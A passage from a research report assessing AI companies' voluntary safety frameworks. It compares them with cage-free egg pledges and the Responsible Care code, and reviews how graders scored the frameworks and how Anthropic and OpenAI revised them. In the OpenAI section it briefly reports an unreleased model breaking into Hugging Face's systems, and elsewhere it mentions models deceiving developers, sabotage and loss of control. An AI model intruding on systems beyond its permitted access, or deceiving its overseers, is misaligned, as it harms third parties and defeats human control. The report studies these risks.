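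Supporters and critics of the frameworks can agree on the facts of a retreat and still disagree about what it means, because their conclusions depend heavily on how likely they think weakening is under a plan that works. Someone who agrees with Karnofsky that a voluntary pause was never a core goal may think that a successful plan would involve rewriting early promises about half the time. Raising that estimate from 30% to 50% makes the final figure about 31%, almost the same as where the funder started. It is better to settle on this estimate before a retreat, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that the plan had always allowed for one.

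These calculations can also go badly wrong if a funder counts related events as separate evidence. Repeating the calculation for each of the twelve companies with frameworks, as though each had decided alone, would raise the chance of success from 30% to about 98%. That is far too high, because companies copied one another and many had made the same promise to the same governments at Seoul. Together, the twelve adoptions are only slightly stronger evidence than one. Likewise, if several companies weaken their frameworks because of the same competition, the funder should not treat each change as a separate piece of evidence.

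### Cage-free eggs

The cage-free campaigns are the best comparison because they too relied on voluntary promises from companies, Open Philanthropy paid for much of the work, and most of the deadlines have passed. Most American egg farms kept their hens in battery cages, which are too small for a hen to flap her wings. Lewis Bollard, who runs Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals, wrote in *Will Companies Make Good on Cage-Free Pledges?* (2019) that advocates persuaded more than 300 American food companies between 2015 and 2017 to promise to stop buying eggs from such farms, mostly by 2025.

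Open Philanthropy counted companies' cage-free pledges as a success long before they were due. In *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, Davis (2018) reserved the word "impact" for major milestones that the organisation was reasonably confident had done some good, at least in expectation. Her example was the cage-free pledges, which four groups had won mainly with $3 million of Open Philanthropy's money. In the same paragraph, she questioned whether the funding had contributed, because much or all of the success may have been inevitable once the first few companies had signed, which was before the funding began.

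By 2019 there was also reason to worry that companies would not keep their pledges. Bollard reported that Marriott and Burger King had postponed early deadlines, and cited a review by Karolina Sarek of the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship. She found that four big food companies had kept only about half of the social responsibility pledges they had made since 2000, and she expected slightly under half of companies to keep new pledges on animal welfare.

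#### How many companies kept their word

For several years the record looked much better than Sarek's forecast. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal groups that counts fulfilled pledges each year, reported that companies had fulfilled 92% of those due by the end of 2024 (Sarfas, 2025, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). Then a large group of pledges came due in 2025. In *Tactics In Practice*, Polanco (2026) found that by early February companies had fulfilled 64% of all pledges due before 2026. The two counts may not use quite the same data, but the rate probably fell mainly because companies fulfilled a much smaller share of the pledges due in 2025 than of the earlier ones.

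Both figures count companies rather than hens. A commenter on *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments*, a forum post about the alliance's report, noted that this overstates progress if the biggest egg buyers are the ones that fall short. The biggest buyers have largely fallen short. Supermarkets and other retailers accounted for 81% of the eggs that the American pledges covered, and Bollard reported in *Crunch time for cage-free* (2025) that Walmart, Kroger and Target had backtracked. However, companies sometimes fulfil a pledge after missing its deadline. The share of fulfilled pledges in one earlier group rose from 89% to 93% after the alliance had published its report, according to a reply on *89% of cage-free egg commitments with deadlines of 2023*.

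Pledge trackers depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Compassion in World Farming's EggTrack and the Humane Society's scorecard were meant to push companies into publishing their progress, and by 2019 eight of the ten biggest American egg buyers did so in some form. The companies supplied the percentages themselves, and nobody verified them. In a report on food manufacturers, The Humane League (2026) found that most had followed through, but that some had removed their policies and others had stopped reporting.

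#### What campaigners did about laggards

Campaigners for cage-free eggs kept pressing companies after they had made pledges. When Marriott and Hilton missed their first deadlines, the Humane League campaigned against them and won broader pledges with tighter timetables. In 2025 American groups concentrated on the supermarket owner Ahold Delhaize, which had extended its deadline by seven years, and on Subway, which had not reported progress for years. They also defended state laws that ban the sale of eggs from caged hens.

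This pressure doesn't always last. By 2025 Marriott had quietly removed its promise to reach 100%, and campaigners had to start again. Other companies narrowed their pledges to regions where they had already done well. Unilever says it uses only cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7%, and it has said it will end its global commitment, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from a campaign against ten such companies. Kraft Heinz's September 2026 policy likewise commits it to cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe.

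#### Did the pledges change anything?

In the decade to 2025, the cage-free share of the American flock rose from about 13% to 45%. Bollard estimates that such shifts have kept more than 300 million American, European and British birds out of battery cages. It is harder to say how much of this is due to pledges. Faunalytics, the research group that published Polanco's report, notes that ten American states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of caged eggs, and that laws may also explain some of the pledges.

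Prices at Target suggest that the law can matter more than a company's pledge. Target had said that cage-free eggs were too expensive for families, and in a Chicago store the cheapest cage-free dozen cost $4.69, while the cheapest caged dozen cost $2.99. But in Michigan, where selling caged eggs is illegal, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99. The big companies that broke their pledges still appear to buy at least a quarter of their eggs cage-free, but Bollard concedes that this may be mainly because of state laws.

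Open Philanthropy commissioned a history of the campaigns from Shane Hamilton of the University of York. The funder's summary, now published as Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025), credits the campaigns with a large part of the rise in cage-free hens. It explains that they worked because a few chains buy a growing share of all food, so each pledge covers many animals, and because advocates used shareholder resolutions to make animal welfare a matter for company boards. This is good evidence of how the campaigns put pressure on companies. But Open Philanthropy funded both the campaigns and the study, and the summary includes no estimate of how many hens would have become cage-free without the campaigns.

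The campaigns still do fairly well on the five tests. The pledges had a clear meaning, and most companies kept them, though many of the largest didn't. Together with the law, the pledges probably changed what companies bought. The advocates' contribution is hard to doubt, though Open Philanthropy's share is less certain.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry is a less encouraging case. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded later in the decade with Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practices that every member had to adopt. The code was substantial on paper but had no explicit penalties for companies that ignored it.

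In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of the programme cleaned up faster than companies that hadn't joined. They followed more than 3,000 facilities from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a US government database to which plants above a certain size must report their toxic emissions. They weighted the emissions by each chemical's toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

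King and Lenox found that the programme's members were dirtier than comparable companies and improved more slowly. Emissions were falling across the industry in those years, so without the comparison to non-members, anyone looking at members before and after would have seen progress and might have credited the programme. They concluded that such programmes are hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the group's reputation while leaving the work to others.

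King and Lenox's study wasn't an experiment, and members may have differed from other companies in ways the data didn't capture. It also measured pollution, not accidents, which the code may have prevented. Still, the study is a serious reason to doubt adoption as a measure of success, because every member had signed up to the code and doing so had no visible benefit for pollution.

### Why AI frameworks are harder to judge

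King and Lenox could do their study only because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. The cage-free campaigns had government figures on hen housing, and anyone can check the eggs in a shop. AI companies run most of their own tests, often before the public knows a model exists, so outsiders usually have to rely on the company's report.

The conditional form of AI companies' commitments makes this worse. A cage-free pledge has a number and a date, so on 1 January 2026 a company either had reached 100% or hadn't. An if-then commitment has no date, so if a company's models stay below the threshold, years can pass without anybody learning whether it would keep its word. Costly adherence is therefore the most informative of the five tests for AI, but also the one that can be applied least often.

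Companies can also rewrite the terms of their pledges. Food companies did this too, but when Unilever dropped its target of 100% worldwide, anyone could compare the old promise with the new one. An AI framework runs to many pages of technical definitions, so a company can raise a threshold or weaken a safeguard in ways that only a specialist would notice, and then truthfully report that it complies with its framework. Anthropic's withdrawal of its unilateral pause commitment was unusually easy to notice.

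Changes in hen housing are also somewhat hard to reverse because they involve buildings and equipment. Most of the cage manufacturers Bollard asked at a trade fair said they had stopped selling new cages in North America and Europe, and a farmer who has just paid for a cage-free barn is unlikely to tear it out if a supermarket drops its pledge. Some of what AI companies have built for their frameworks, such as better security around model weights, may last for the same reason. A promise to wait lacks this protection, because keeping it once doesn't make it easier to keep again.

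Finally, partial compliance may be worth much less for AI safety frameworks than for cage-free pledges. Hens that leave their cages are better off even if half the hens stay caged, but if only half of AI companies keep their promises, a dangerous model from one of the others can still do the harm the frameworks were meant to prevent.

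## Which companies published a framework, and how good are the documents?

Twenty companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and twelve of them have published a safety framework. The deadline for publishing was the AI summit that opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

| When the framework came out | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul announcement of May 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
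| Between the announcement and the deadline | Magic, Naver, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon |
| By March 2025 | Cohere, Nvidia |
| Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing at the latest count | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

METR (2025) counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, including xAI's draft, and found the same twelve companies that December. The deadline seems to have mattered, since nine companies published their first framework in the ten months after Seoul and none of the remaining signatories did so in the next nine months.

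IBM and Samsung are partial cases in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of companies' safety frameworks. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices but did not include a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The six companies without a framework include all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI). The most recent check on any of the six is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. It found that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework. It didn't cover the other four.

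DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, have no framework either. But they never signed the Seoul commitments, so they haven't broken a promise.

### Twelve documents, six complete ones

The count of twelve is generous because some of the documents lack parts the Seoul text asked for. According to METR's December 2025 comparison, the frameworks from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia have no capability thresholds. Cohere's mostly covers problems such as malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. The company said it left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating models because research on those dangers was too immature. That view is defensible, but the Seoul signatories had promised a document focused on severe risks.

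To carry out the Seoul promise never to exceed an intolerable level of risk, a framework needs thresholds, conditions for holding back a release and conditions for halting development. In METR's comparison, only six of the twenty signatories had frameworks with all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon and xAI had no conditions for halting development, and Magic had none for holding back a release. The comparison predates Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to give up its unilateral pause commitment.

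### xAI's late framework

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the Seoul deadline only with a draft. It promised a revised version within three months, which would have been May 2025, but May passed without one. In July the company released a new model, Grok 4, without any safety report, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). The final framework is dated 20 August 2025, more than six months after the Seoul deadline and about three months after xAI's own.

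Despite the extra time, xAI's final framework was weaker than its draft in several places. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the two versions. In the February draft, xAI committed to having outsiders red-team its safeguards. The August version said only that xAI "may" give vetted outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. The draft also committed xAI to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency, while the final version said it "may" do so. xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released a month before the final version, had exceeded those thresholds in tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

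METR still counts xAI among the nine companies with thresholds, and notes that its framework relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks. The final version sets out five steps by which somebody could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, a list that Stelling and colleagues consider the best published example of its kind. But the framework commits xAI to very little action on these risks. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 22% for identifying risks, above the median for the twelve companies, and 5% for dealing with them, the lowest of the twelve.

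### The Midas Project's tracker

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, graded the sixteen original signatories as the deadline passed. In its Seoul Commitment Tracker, the group checked whether each company had fulfilled every part of the promise. The grades reflected its own view of how good each written policy was and, where there was evidence, how well the company had carried it out.

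The Midas Project (2025) announced on 19 February that ten of the sixteen had fallen short on at least one component, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. Six companies got an F, and six of the original signatories never published a full framework. If these are the same six, four others fell short despite having published something.

The group found that every company's thresholds were vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing dangers that safety researchers had warned about, such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

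Meta published its framework on time but promised little in it. For its most dangerous models, Meta says it will protect the weights from theft as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Meta decides what is commercially practicable, so it could rule out any expensive safeguard.

### SaferAI's ratings

Simeon Campos's SaferAI has rated AI companies' risk management since 2024. *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow 2024, in TIME) reported the first results, which scored six companies on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic came first with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak", and it gave xAI a zero.

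In July 2025 SaferAI published new ratings on a different scale. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0% for a practice the framework doesn't mention to 100% for an exemplary one, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic again scored highest, at 35%, and no company rated better than "weak".

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both received lower ratings than in 2024, but this doesn't show that their practices had declined, because SaferAI had changed what it measured. The first ratings drew on everything a company had published, including research papers and reports on individual models, while the new ones covered only the framework. SaferAI reasoned that a research paper may describe something a company did once, but a framework commits the company to keep doing it.

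#### How the scores work

Stelling and colleagues, a SaferAI team that includes Campos, described the method most fully in their study of the twelve frameworks. They took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The four equally weighted groups of criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may" do something. The team published its reasons, with quotations, for all 780 scores.

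One criterion is whether a company has described the most harm it is willing to risk. Meta scored 75% because it lists specific catastrophes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI, which scored 50%, gives a figure for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but nothing comparable for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind scored 10%. It refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

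No company scored above 10% on a related criterion, which is whether it states the probability of such harm it would accept. For example, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of that harm it would accept. Campos criticized Anthropic's first policy for the same omission in 2023, and no company had fixed it by the time eleven more had published frameworks.

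#### What the study found

The overall scores run from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The frameworks are best at describing how a company decides whether to build or release a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. They are much weaker on several points that an outsider would need in order to hold a company to its word:

- **How well safeguards must work.** No company gives a measurable standard, such as the share of attempts to get around a model's restrictions that may succeed.
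- **Loss of control.** The median score for measures against models that act against their developers' wishes is 6%. Companies mostly describe research they hope to do.
- **Stopping.** No company scored above 50% for its commitment to halt development if safeguards fall short. xAI, one of the four that reached 50%, says it "may temporarily" shut a system down if the risk is "material and unjustifiable".
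- **Outside checks.** All twelve scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic promised roughly annual reviews by a third party, but only of whether it had followed its procedures.

Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold the companies to account. This is a poor result on the test of substance, although an outsider could catch a company breaking a few of the commitments. For example, Anthropic and Naver both said how often they would test their models, so anyone with access to the test dates could check whether they had kept to that schedule. But the commitments that would burden a company most tend to depend on words like "sufficient" and "appropriate", which the company interprets.

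The standard is deliberately demanding, and airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to develop their practices, so the low percentages don't mean that the frameworks are only a third or a fifth as good as they could realistically be. The paper estimates what AI companies could manage now by combining the highest scores that any company got on each criterion. A company that copied the best parts of every framework would score 54%, three times the median.

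This is useful evidence that companies could promise more, though 54% is probably too high. Taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion also selects the scorers' most generous judgements. Some promises are also easier for companies that aren't close to a dangerous model. Companies outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, for instance, promised annual external audits. The leading companies may be able to learn from these examples, but the authors acknowledge that smaller developers may face less pressure to carry out what they write.

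### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes a broader report card about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Safety frameworks are one area, and the others include testing, harms that AI is already causing, and preparation for extreme risks.

The institute's staff collected evidence from public documents and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the areas they knew about. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall grade. No company got an overall grade above C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities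 grow* (2026) led with the index's finding that leading companies had weakened earlier commitments.

The grades for safety frameworks alone were a little higher at the top. They appear here with those from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, and the scores from Stelling and colleagues:

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
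|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not covered | Not covered |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not covered | Not covered |
| Amazon | 18% | Not covered | Not covered |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not covered | Not covered |
| Magic | 11% | Not covered | Not covered |
| Naver | 10% | Not covered | Not covered |
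| Cohere | 8% | Not covered | Not covered |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | D- |
| Alibaba | No framework | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F |
| Mistral | No framework | Not covered | F |

The reviewers thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed and liked its provisions for outside review. They gave Google DeepMind credit for matching its security measures to RAND's security levels, but criticised it for having no audits and no clear decision-maker. They objected that OpenAI's executives can overrule its internal safety advisory group. They praised Meta for its analysis of how disasters could happen, but found it inadequate on chemical and biological weapons. xAI's framework names nobody with the authority to act when a model crosses a threshold, so they considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

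Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D-, although neither has a framework. The reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams and for signing other commitments, although one reviewer dismissed those as generic. xAI, which has published a framework, got a grade only one step higher. The grade is therefore partly a judgement of the company, and SaferAI's scores are a better guide to the document alone.

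### How far to trust the grades

These graders all work mainly from what companies choose to publish. A company that makes detailed promises and ignores them will therefore score better than one with careful internal practices and a short framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this about their own study. They also checked only whether a framework describes a practice, not whether the practice is any good, so a company can earn points for defining a threshold that is far too high or hiring an auditor who doesn't know the subject. A low score is more informative than a high one, because nobody can hold a company to a commitment that isn't in its framework.

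Companies also revise the documents faster than researchers grade them. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at 34%. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by the latest update of METR's *Published company policies*.

The index's reviewers did see a newer version, and Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B- after the company had dropped its unilateral pause commitment. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The rise might mean that the others valued the additions to the policy more than they minded the loss. But it could also be noise, because the panel gained a member between the two editions and not every expert grades every area. If five of them graded frameworks, two moving from a C to a B would be enough to raise the average from C+ to B-. The institute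 keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell what happened, and a one-step change isn't worth much attention.

Agreement between the graders is also weaker evidence than it looks. The institute's own panel did the grading, but its section on frameworks used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence. When both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, they are relying partly on the same evidence. The index puts Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead by one percentage point because Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

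#### Graders with a cause

None of the three graders is neutral about AI policy. Campos criticised these policies from the start. When Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, announced the latest index, he said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". The institute also organised an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the statement. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Both indicators affect a company's overall grade but not its grade for frameworks.

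An organisation that wants binding rules has a reason to find voluntary documents inadequate. The institute's use of outside experts only partly solves this problem, since one of the seven, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. SaferAI's safeguard is that it publishes its reasons and the passages they rest on. Readers can check the main findings, such as the missing probabilities and the discretionary language, against the frameworks themselves.

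SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it scored, G42's, which came third, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. SaferAI discloses its role, which can matter even if the scoring was unbiased, because a framework written with help from the people who designed the test will tend to include what the test rewards. Even with that help, G42 scored only 24%.

Mistral has replied that the index penalises open models, those whose weights anyone can download. This complaint is reasonable for some indicators. For instance, it grades companies on how well they stop users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is very hard to do once the weights are public. The complaint is also reasonable for the parts of a framework that deal with theft, since anyone can already download an open model. But Mistral got its F for frameworks because it hasn't published one, and a company that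 releases open models can still do so. Meta published its framework in February 2025, when it was already giving away the weights of its Llama models. DeepSeek also releases open models and also got an F, but unlike Mistral, it had never promised to write a framework.

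## How have the promises changed since?

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. This is a fair finding, but the changes differ greatly in size because some of the companies had originally promised much more than others. The companies have also added some commitments.

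### Anthropic before 2026

Anthropic replaced its first policy after thirteen months. It said version 2.0, released in October 2024, reflected what it had learned from a year of applying the rules.

The change to the escape clause mattered most later. The 2023 version had applied only in an extreme emergency. The new clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in a much more ordinary situation, when another developer had passed one of the same capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

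This clearly weakened the promise and attracted little attention. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who compared the versions for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), point out that the clause was in a footnote (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

Anthropic weakened another part of the policy in May 2025, just before the company had to comply with it. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, and on 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 safeguards. The new version no longer required level 3 security to stop theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process a model's weights.

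There is a decent case for this exclusion, since theft by a trusted engineer is among the hardest attacks to stop. But it made Anthropic's level 3 standard easier to meet eight days before the release, so anyone who asked in late May whether Anthropic met the standard was asking about the weaker version. The change was also easy to miss, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both open by describing the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

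### Version 3.0

Anthropic removed that sentence on 24 February 2026, when it published version 3.0 and gave up its unilateral pause commitment. It also changed much else:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training or delay release | No commitment to pause | Weaker |
| Security against state hackers | Anthropic's own requirement for more capable models, never clearly defined | A recommendation to the whole industry | Weaker |
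| AI that automates AI research | A written safety case once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A much higher threshold, and no promise of a safety case | Weaker |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks | Nuclear and radiological weapons covered, cyberattacks under assessment | Removed | Weaker |
| Sabotage by a model | No separate category | A category of its own | Stronger |
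| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | An assessment of overall risk every three to six months, including some models that only staff use | Stronger |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards for models beyond level 3 | A public roadmap of specific but non-binding goals | Unclear |
| Outside review of risk assessments | Not required | Required in rare cases | Stronger |
| A competitor with better safeguards | No promise | A significant effort to match them if the cost is similar | Stronger |

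Anthropic weakened its promises about more capable future models. It did not lower any safeguard it already had, and it promised to keep at least its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic's old policy set a threshold for automated AI research at a model that could do all the work of a junior, remote-only researcher at the company. Once a model reached it, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had made the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 sets the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. A model could reach the old threshold long before the new one, and version 3.0 has no threshold in between.

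Anthropic's removal of cyberattacks from its framework looks worse in hindsight. The company gave no explanation, and Williams and Freund suggest it may have come to think such attacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. About six months later, OpenAI concluded that one of its models had reached the highest danger level on its scale for cyberattacks.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said its plan had partly worked. The policy had pushed it to build stronger safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers had put some of the ideas into law. But the company gave three reasons it could no longer keep the old structure.

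1. The tests gave unclear answers. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models had also arrived by the time such studies finished.
2. Governments had moved slowly, and in the United States the political mood had turned against regulation. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, which was unlikely if the company itself wasn't sure that the model had crossed it.
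3. Some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

The RAND report supports the change less than it seems to. Anthropic quoted the report on level 5, but it also turned level 4 into a recommendation, and level 4 corresponds to Anthropic's own old standard for models beyond level 3. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, made a better argument. He thought that protecting the weights from state-backed hackers within the next two years would require Anthropic to stop developing AI, possibly for years, or to restrict its models enough to have a similar effect. He was arguing that the safeguard would require a very large sacrifice, which is different from saying that nobody can build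 it.

Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher standards to be easy to meet. The company said it rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose. It deserves some credit for that, because few outsiders would have noticed.

#### What Anthropic added

A Risk Report covers Anthropic's models together. It describes their capabilities, how people could misuse them or they could go wrong by themselves, and the safeguards in place, then assesses the overall risk. It must also explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead. Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier developer did this in a structured way. If the decision rests partly on the argument that competitors are creating the same risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

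The requirement for outside review applies only when a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-level research teams in fields that matter to international security, and only if Anthropic has removed significant parts of the public report. Anthropic said in February that none of its models met the conditions, though it was already trying out reviews. Karnofsky argued that hardly any qualified reviewers existed, so a firm promise for later would create demand for them without tying the company to a bad reviewer now. He also conceded that the threshold should ideally have been somewhat lower, and that the team had run short of time to refine it.

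The Frontier Safety Roadmap is supposed to make staff treat safeguards as urgent, as the threat of a pause did before. Anthropic calls its goals ambitious but achievable and will grade its own progress in public. Some early evidence suggests that this can work. One goal was to build an automated system that could find ways around Claude's restrictions on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic had moderate confidence that it could do this by 1 January 2027, and finished on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company chose the goal and judged the result itself, and a research target doesn't delay a profitable release. But the goal was a specific, dated promise, and the old policy had few of those.

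In October Anthropic also set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on how fast AI development should go, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported.

#### Four more versions by July

Anthropic updated the policy four times in the next five months. Version 3.1, from April, states that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic said this was also true under version 3.0. Being free to pause is hardly a commitment, since any company may stop selling its own product.

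The latest known version is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The main changes since version 3.1 are harder to classify as weaker or stronger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on policy changes since the previous report. It lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to redactions and to how the company reviews its reports. This list helps outsiders, who would otherwise have to compare long documents every few weeks.

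### OpenAI

OpenAI has replaced its framework once, in April 2025, and is working on another rewrite. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted to focus more sharply on the risks that mattered most and set clearer requirements for reducing them.

The change that drew the most attention was a new clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI could now release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". This is correct but leaves out the conditions. OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger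 than the other developer's.

OpenAI's clause is weaker than the 2023 text, which had no such exception, but narrower than the clause Anthropic had adopted six months earlier. Anthropic could use its exception when a competitor was merely about to pass a threshold, and it did not promise to keep its safeguards ahead of that competitor's. Press coverage gave the impression that OpenAI's clause was the broader one, probably because OpenAI announced its clause and Anthropic's was in a footnote.

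OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, one of the four dangers in its first framework. It said it would deal with the problem through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political uses of its products, and investigations of misuse. Those measures may suit everyday manipulation better than a framework for catastrophes does. But they don't include a capability threshold, so no test result would oblige OpenAI to hold back a persuasive model. OpenAI has partly reversed this weakening. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with new laws, includes harmful manipulation as one of four kinds of risk.

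Other changes are harder to judge. OpenAI reduced its four risk levels to two, "high" and "critical". The old "low" and "medium" ratings had placed no limit on release, but they had given outsiders an early sign of rising risk. The old rule also required a model to score "medium" or below with its safeguards on before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 instead requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company's leadership decides whether they do, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee. OpenAI had also scored its own models under the old rule, so release already depended on the company's judgement, and the new rule mainly makes that more obvious.

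The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out a more serious gap. OpenAI had promised to apply safeguards during the development of any model that reached a "critical" threshold, whether or not it planned to release the model, but it hadn't specified which ones. This was not yet urgent at the time.

In August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have "critical" cyberattack capabilities. Shortly before, another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August the company said it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's reason, given in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was that building and testing very capable models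 had become dangerous even before release. The new framework is meant to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the replacement yet. It was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. The planned replacement would be stronger in one respect, because it would give more detailed rules for training, which earlier versions treated briefly. Outsiders do not yet know whether the replacement will keep the escape clause or the promise of safeguards for "critical" models.

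### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind made the same move a year before Anthropic and received far less criticism. The second version of its framework, from February 2025, described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company said that its own adoption might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. It reasoned that some safeguards do society little good if only one company has them. For example, if one developer guards its weights against theft and another with an equally dangerous model does not, a thief will steal the second model.

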